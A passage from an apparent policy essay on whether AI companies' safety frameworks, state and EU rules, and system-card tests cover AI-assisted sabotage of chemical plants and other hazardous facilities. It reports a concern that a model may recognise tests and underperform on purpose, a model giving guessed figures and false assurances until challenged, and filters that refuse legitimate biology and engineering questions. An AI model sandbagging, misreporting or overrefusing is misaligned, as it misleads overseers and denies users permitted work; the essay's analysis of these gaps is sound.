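On the other reading, an attack on a plant's computers is a cyberattack, and it matters little whether it causes a blackout or a gas release. A company that also counted the attack under chemical risk would be counting it twice.

The Frontier Model Forum's report supports this reading. It advises companies to start with the worst outcomes that hacking could cause, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. A deadly release from a chemical plant or waterworks seems to qualify. OpenAI's governance framework includes attacks on critical systems in its definition of cyber risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions the hacking of industrial systems in explaining its highest cyber level. Google's cyber threshold covers "high impact cyber attacks" without limiting the kind of harm.

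The companies' rules for users also treat attacks on infrastructure separately from CBRN weapons. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists the serious crimes that the company's models should refuse to help with, including CBRN weapons and, separately, damage to physical infrastructure and hacking of digital infrastructure in critical sectors. An attack on a chlorine store would easily fit the infrastructure entries.

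Anthropic also has protections that its scaling policy doesn't mention. According to SecurityBrief UK, the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block cyber-physical sabotage, ransomware and other prohibited uses. Anthropic could change these product safeguards without revising its scaling policy, but for now they may do more to stop an attacker than a threshold would.

Another, practical argument is that once a company decides a model is dangerously good at hacking, it can restrict hacking in general without foreseeing each target. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest cyber level, and it did not need evidence that Astra could cause a chemical release to do so. Safeguards that stop a user from breaking into a company network would also hinder someone trying to reach a fertiliser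 plant through its office computers.

This works well when breaking in is the step the attacker needs help with. It works less well for an insider like Vitek Boden, who already had the equipment and knew the Maroochy sewage system. A disgruntled plant employee might need no help with hacking, only with understanding how the process behaves when its safeguards fail. Those are ordinary engineering questions, and blocking all of them would hamper the people who keep plants safe. Such questions also don't clearly belong under either cyber offence or weapons development.

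Cyber thresholds are also often vague about who the attacker is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for not specifying whether they mean a novice or an expert, which it argues can lead them to underestimate the risk. The distinction matters for a plant because an expert who already understands the process may need only a little help to do serious damage. OpenAI partly answers the criticism, since its second cyber tier refers to substantial uplift for small organisations. Google specifies "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN but no type of attacker for cyber.

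### When the choice of category changes the result

Most of the texts fit better if sabotage of a hazardous facility is classed as a cyberattack rather than as a chemical weapon. The passages on hacking were plainly written with infrastructure in mind, but there is little sign that the passages on chemical weapons were written with chemical plants in mind. Even so, the category may be more than a label.

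Google's framework has a critical level for both CBRN and cyber, set at harm on a "severe" scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, but not for cyber, covering attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". Suppose an AI made it materially easier to hack plants and cause releases that each killed about ten people, and Google considered that significant but not severe. If Google treated the releases as chemical threats, the model could reach the tracked level, and Google would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. If Google treated them only as cyberattacks, the model would reach no level.

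Whether Anthropic's scaling policy has a relevant threshold depends on how the attack is categorised. The company's compliance framework covers cyber offence and, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, all four CBRN threats, so the risk could still be examined there. But Anthropic wrote that framework to satisfy the law, so how far it protects against a hacked plant may depend on what the law covers.

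### What California and New York count

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

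- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a hacker uses an AI system to break into a fertiliser plant and cause an ammonia release that kills 60 people. The death toll is high enough, but the cyberattack clause does not apply if the hacker directed each step, because that counts as meaningful human oversight. This seriously weakens the claim that cyber categories already cover facility sabotage. At Monterrey, for example, a person directed the AI throughout.

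SB 53's weapons clause might still apply to a hacked plant. It covers the creation or "release" of a chemical weapon but does not define the term. California's separate criminal law on weapons of mass destruction includes the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon. That gives prosecutors and regulators a decent argument that ammonia released by a hack counts as a chemical weapon. But a company could reasonably read the clause as covering only purpose-made weapons, and leave hacked plants out of its published framework.

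If an AI agent had planned and carried out the whole attack after a single instruction, the cyberattack clause would probably apply. GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a simulated company network without human help, so this clause may cover more attacks as agents improve. It seems odd, though, that the law covers an AI acting alone more clearly than one helping a person do the same damage.

New York law probably treats such sabotage the same way California law does. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the act close to California's law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the threshold in both states as more than 50 people or $1 billion.

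Both laws are mainly about transparency. A developer that left cyberattacks on hazardous plants out of its framework might have to defend the omission to a regulator, but neither law bans a model just because it could help someone sabotage a plant.

### Why the European code is clearer

The EU Code of Practice covers risks from enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents", including help with the release of related materials. An intruder who lets chlorine out of a tank has released a chemical material, even if no one calls the chlorine a weapon. The word "accidents" probably refers mostly to events such as laboratory leaks, but the definition does not exclude industrial sites. The Code's cyber category separately covers large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure.

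Companies must also look for risks outside the Code's named categories. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, hosted on the website of the AI evaluator METR, gives risks to critical infrastructure as one example. The AI Act's preamble lists major accidents among the possible effects of advanced models, and mentions the models' capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure.

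The Code directs companies to treat CBRN and cyber offence as systemic risks in every case. A gas leak in one town may seem too local to fit the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which is one that can spread "at scale", but a model that helped with one attack could help with many.

The Code's broad definitions do not guarantee careful assessment, because each company sets its own risk tiers. OpenAI copied the Code's wording almost exactly, but its chemical risk tiers would not cover a cyberattack on an ammonia tank. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these definitions.

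### How many people have to be hurt?

A framework or law that covers facility sabotage may still exclude an ordinary release, because most releases hurt too few people to meet its threshold. The table compares the thresholds with two accidents by size alone, as if an AI-assisted hacker had caused them. At Graniteville, nine people died and 69 were hospitalized. Bhopal's official death toll is 5,295.

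| Threshold | Graniteville | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, if a hospital admission counts as a serious injury | Yes |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Probably not: only deaths count towards its figure of 50 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Yes |
| Google, tracked level (CBRN only) | Possibly | Yes |
| Google, critical levels | Probably not | Probably |
| Anthropic, scaling policy | No | Unclear |

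OpenAI uses its figure of 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, so the company could decide that a smaller release also qualifies. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count Bhopal, because its policy generally uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical disaster in one city would not destabilise the world, but the policy's lower weapons threshold mentions only "catastrophic damages", which might include it. Anthropic says in a footnote that it deals with legal definitions like California's in separate documents.

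An attack could also meet some of these thresholds through property damage. The Buncefield explosion killed nobody but cost around £1 billion in total. A hacker who caused a similar fire might therefore meet the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, depending on how much of the cost counted as property damage.

A threshold based on one incident's death toll also leaves out how likely the incident is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues for using expected harm instead, and for separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. Google's critical levels already refer to expected harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

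As an invented example, suppose an AI model led to ten extra serious attempts a year against sites where a release would kill 5,000 people, and each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success:

10 attempts × 0.001 × 5,000 deaths = 50 expected deaths per year

A company using this method would count the 50 deaths whether it classified the attempts as a chemical or a cyber risk, but only if it had thought of the scenario. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the method only to cyber and biological risks, so the total would include an attack on a chemical plant only if someone listed it among the cyber scenarios.

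## Would current AI tests notice a model that could help cause a release?

Current tests would probably detect a large improvement in an AI model's ability to break into a plant's network, but would probably miss one in its ability to work out how the plant's process could become dangerous. AI companies publish their test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. The chemical tests in these cards are about weapons, and the nuclear tests are mostly secret.

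### What the chemical tests ask

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how such tests work. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Specialists in chemical and biological defence used a version of the model without the usual safeguards to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They rated their own scenarios for feasibility and uplift. The uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could offer.

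Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different scores, these results are weak evidence of how much the model would help with a chemical weapon.

Nearly all the rest of the testing was on biology. Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test, on subjects such as virology and the design of genetic sequences, and none on chemistry. Outside organisations wrote most of them. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, also graded one against the work of 57 people from the field. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a similar imbalance, with about one page in the chemical section and about nine in the biological sections. Anthropic may be giving biology priority because an infectious disease can keep spreading long after a cloud of gas would have dispersed.

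*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the newest version, released in November. Teams had 16 hours for a research task on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new. The rare-earth task may be closer to industrial chemistry than the others, but it seems to have tested research skills rather than an understanding of how a running plant fails.

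OpenAI has a "Biological and Chemical" category, but in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the headings for the tests that decide a model's level mention only biological capabilities. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of the newer tests. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The others involve computational biology and a simulated laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life scientists, lists eight tests in the same category, and their names all refer to biology or laboratory procedures.

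Google has described tests on a wider range of material. Its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 mentioned 50 questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear information, with answers graded by specialists, and a separate multiple-choice test on chemistry. The report is weak evidence of what Google asked Gemini 4 more than two years later.

### What result triggers safeguards

Anthropic sets benchmarks for test results it considers notable, then makes an overall judgement about safeguards, so no single score triggers them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the benchmark of 0.80. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

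Anthropic decided that the model might cross its lower weapons threshold, which covers help for people with basic training. It already treated earlier models as having crossed that threshold, so the safeguards were in place. They include classifiers (automated filters that check conversations as they happen) and payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards.

The higher threshold is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short because it had few original ideas and misjudged practical difficulties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, reaches the same conclusion about that model. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 assessment, points out that testing now focuses on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, since Anthropic already assumes they can help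 beginners.

Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed it. That is a fair request, because outsiders can check the scores but can't check the decision without knowing the cutoff.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of the biological tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it may be recognising tests and holding back. OpenAI found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, but there is no proof that it held back on these tests. A model could also recognise a new test on hazardous plants and hold back.

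Outside testers can catch failures that a company has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. The assessment covered biological misuse, so it would not have revealed a similar failure to refuse requests for help attacking chemical plants.

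Some of the evidence is not public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted public version of the company's August assessment, has a section on what it withholds. Withholding a full test question is reasonable when it could help an attacker, but a company could still name the subjects it tests.

### The nuclear classifier

The most secret AI tests are those for nuclear risks. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. NNSA staff tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect sensitive information, they gave Anthropic only general results and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results.

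In August 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so NNSA drew up a list of warning signs and Anthropic used it to write a few hundred artificial prompts for testing. The classifier caught about 95% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

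A test of that size can't rule out a false alarm rate of around 1%. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about nuclear news from the Middle East, and a second check cleared them.

The classifier probably does little to prevent sabotage of a nuclear power station. It is meant to block help with nuclear weapons while allowing questions about nuclear power, medicine and coursework. A saboteur who asked how a reactor's cooling can fail would look much like the students and safety engineers who usually ask that question.

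It is also unclear how much nuclear testing Anthropic still does. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a heading for CBRN risks. But according to a summary of the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the threat models behind that year's CBRN tests focused on biology. The September 2026 card has no nuclear or radiological heading. Anthropic may still run the classifier and work with NNSA without reporting it in the card.

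### Four abilities, two of them tested

An intruder who wanted to cause a release would need several kinds of ability, and a model could help with each of them separately.

| Ability | Published tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber tests; simulated networks at Britain's AI Security Institute | Good |
| Control engineering | The institute's simulated industrial attack; Forescout's trial on one controller | Partial |
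| Knowledge of process hazards | None known | None known |
| Judgement of physical effect | Experts' feasibility ratings, for weapons scenarios only | None known for plants |

A company or government may have tested the last two privately. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives some indirect evidence of what models can do. It reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests. Models that can do this have some grasp of physical engineering, but designing a device is different from predicting how a chemical process will behave when its safeguards fail.

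Anthropic's weapons testing suggests that models still judge physical matters badly. The specialists who tested Mythos 5.1 found calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Until challenged, the model also assured users that practical obstacles would not be a problem. Anthropic suspects these faults were somewhat worse in the version the specialists used, but it saw similar ones in the finished model.

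At a chemical plant, mistakes like these would probably just cause a shutdown. But people who knew the subject caught the model's errors more often. A model like this may therefore be more dangerous when used by a disgruntled process engineer than by a skilled hacker who has never worked at a plant.

### Why a dangerous model could pass

A model that is no use for making a nerve agent and only fair at hacking would pass the chemical weapons tests and stay below the cyber threshold. If it were also very good at process engineering, it could still help someone who already had access to a plant, and no published test would have measured that ability.

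A rough calculation shows why this could matter. For an attack on a tank with a relief valve:

chance of a release = chance of getting in × chance of making the process unsafe × chance that the relief valve fails

The figures below are invented, apart from the 1 in 100 for the relief valve, which comes from the ammonia tank example.

| | Getting in | Making the process unsafe | Relief valve fails | Chance of a release |
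|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A model that helps only with hacking | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A model that helps only with the process | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A model that helps with both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 2,000 |

In this example, the model with process knowledge adds more risk than the model with hacking knowledge, but only the hacking model would score higher on a cyber test. Other figures could reverse the order. But if intruders using a model already got in nine times out of ten, better hacking could add very little risk, and most of the remaining software risk would depend on knowledge that nobody has tested.

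### Would the cyber threshold trip first?

One objection is that tests of hacking ability would already have flagged any model good enough to help with such an attack. This has happened for the strongest models. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, and both GPT-6.2 models have also reached it. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main safety policy, but it puts cyber safeguards on Fable. The model in the example, which is strong at engineering but mediocre at hacking, is therefore unlike today's leading systems.

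A model that could help cause a release might be weaker or more specialised than those at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Many of the controllers that attackers reached in July 2026 had weak passwords or none, so a model far below that level could still help somebody reach one. OpenAI also has a lower cyber level, which would catch some of these models.

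Even after a model crosses the threshold, the safeguards that follow are mostly designed to detect hacking. They could miss an insider like Boden, and other attackers could get hacking help from a different model, perhaps an open-weight one. In either case, the conversation about the industrial process might contain nothing that a cyber filter was built to find.

The reply shows that companies are not ignoring the most capable models, but it doesn't show that their safeguards cover the engineering half of the problem.

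### Textbooks and relief valves

Another reply is that process-safety knowledge is already public. Universities teach it, and regulators publish detailed accident reports so that other plants can learn from them. A model that only repeated this material would add nothing and would score 0 for uplift on Anthropic's scale.

But the same scale gives a score of 2 to help that saves an expert time and "fills gaps in adjacent domains". A hacker who does not understand chemical processes has that kind of gap. Much of virology is also in textbooks, but companies still test models on it because applying knowledge to a particular case is harder than looking it up.

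One of Anthropic's exercises gives some idea how far a model can fill such a gap. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired biologists with people skilled at using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

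There were only five teams, and a microbiologist is much closer to a plant pathologist than a hacker is to a chemical engineer. The teams also only wrote a plan, which nobody tested. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that a lack of training will keep specialist knowledge out of an attacker's reach.

The last reply is that physical barriers limit the harm whatever help a model gives. This is true of a tank with a sound relief valve, and it is a good reason for companies to put biological tests first, but it is less true of a site where the last working barrier is software. AI companies don't know which kind of site a user has in mind, so they can't rely on a physical barrier being there.

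### What refusals would cost safety engineers

If companies decided that this was a gap, it would probably be a mistake to close it by training models to refuse questions about how hazardous processes fail, even though that would be the simplest fix. Engineers who carry out a process hazard analysis need much the same information as an attacker would, so a model that refused to discuss it would be useless for much of process safety.

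Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a broad filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because people who want to do harm can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. In August 2026 it cut the blocks by about 85% after too many false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the restrictions on some subjects, including virology and toxicology. Chemical safety engineers also need toxicology to know how much of a gas people can breathe before it harms them. It is unclear whether the remaining filter blocks such questions.

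Filters can also interfere with unrelated work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking some harmless requests while it improves the filters.

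For process safety, false alarms would outnumber real ones. Suppose engineers, students and others have a million conversations a month with a model about process hazards, and ten of those are malicious. A filter that caught 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop nine or ten malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Most of the attackers would fail even without the filter, and some of the blocked users would be trying to prevent accidents, so this many false alarms would be harder to justify than if each attacker were likely to kill many people.

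Accidents are also much better documented than attacks. A filter that made hazard reviews even slightly worse could cause more harm than it prevented. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

A narrower filter would block fewer legitimate questions. It could flag signs that somebody wants to make a plant unsafe, such as a request to hide a change from the operators, and allow general questions about hazards. Anthropic's safeguards against cyber-physical sabotage may already work somewhat like this. But this kind of filter would miss a careful attacker who asked only ordinary engineering questions, the same weakness that led Anthropic to block so much biology.

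Companies could instead give fuller access to people they have checked. Anthropic lets organisations apply for Mythos if they work on cybersecurity or biomedical research, and a similar scheme could cover process-safety engineers. This would suit a large chemical company with staff to handle the application, but a small waterworks with one operator and a part-time contractor probably wouldn't apply. Its staff would be limited to the questions the public version answers.
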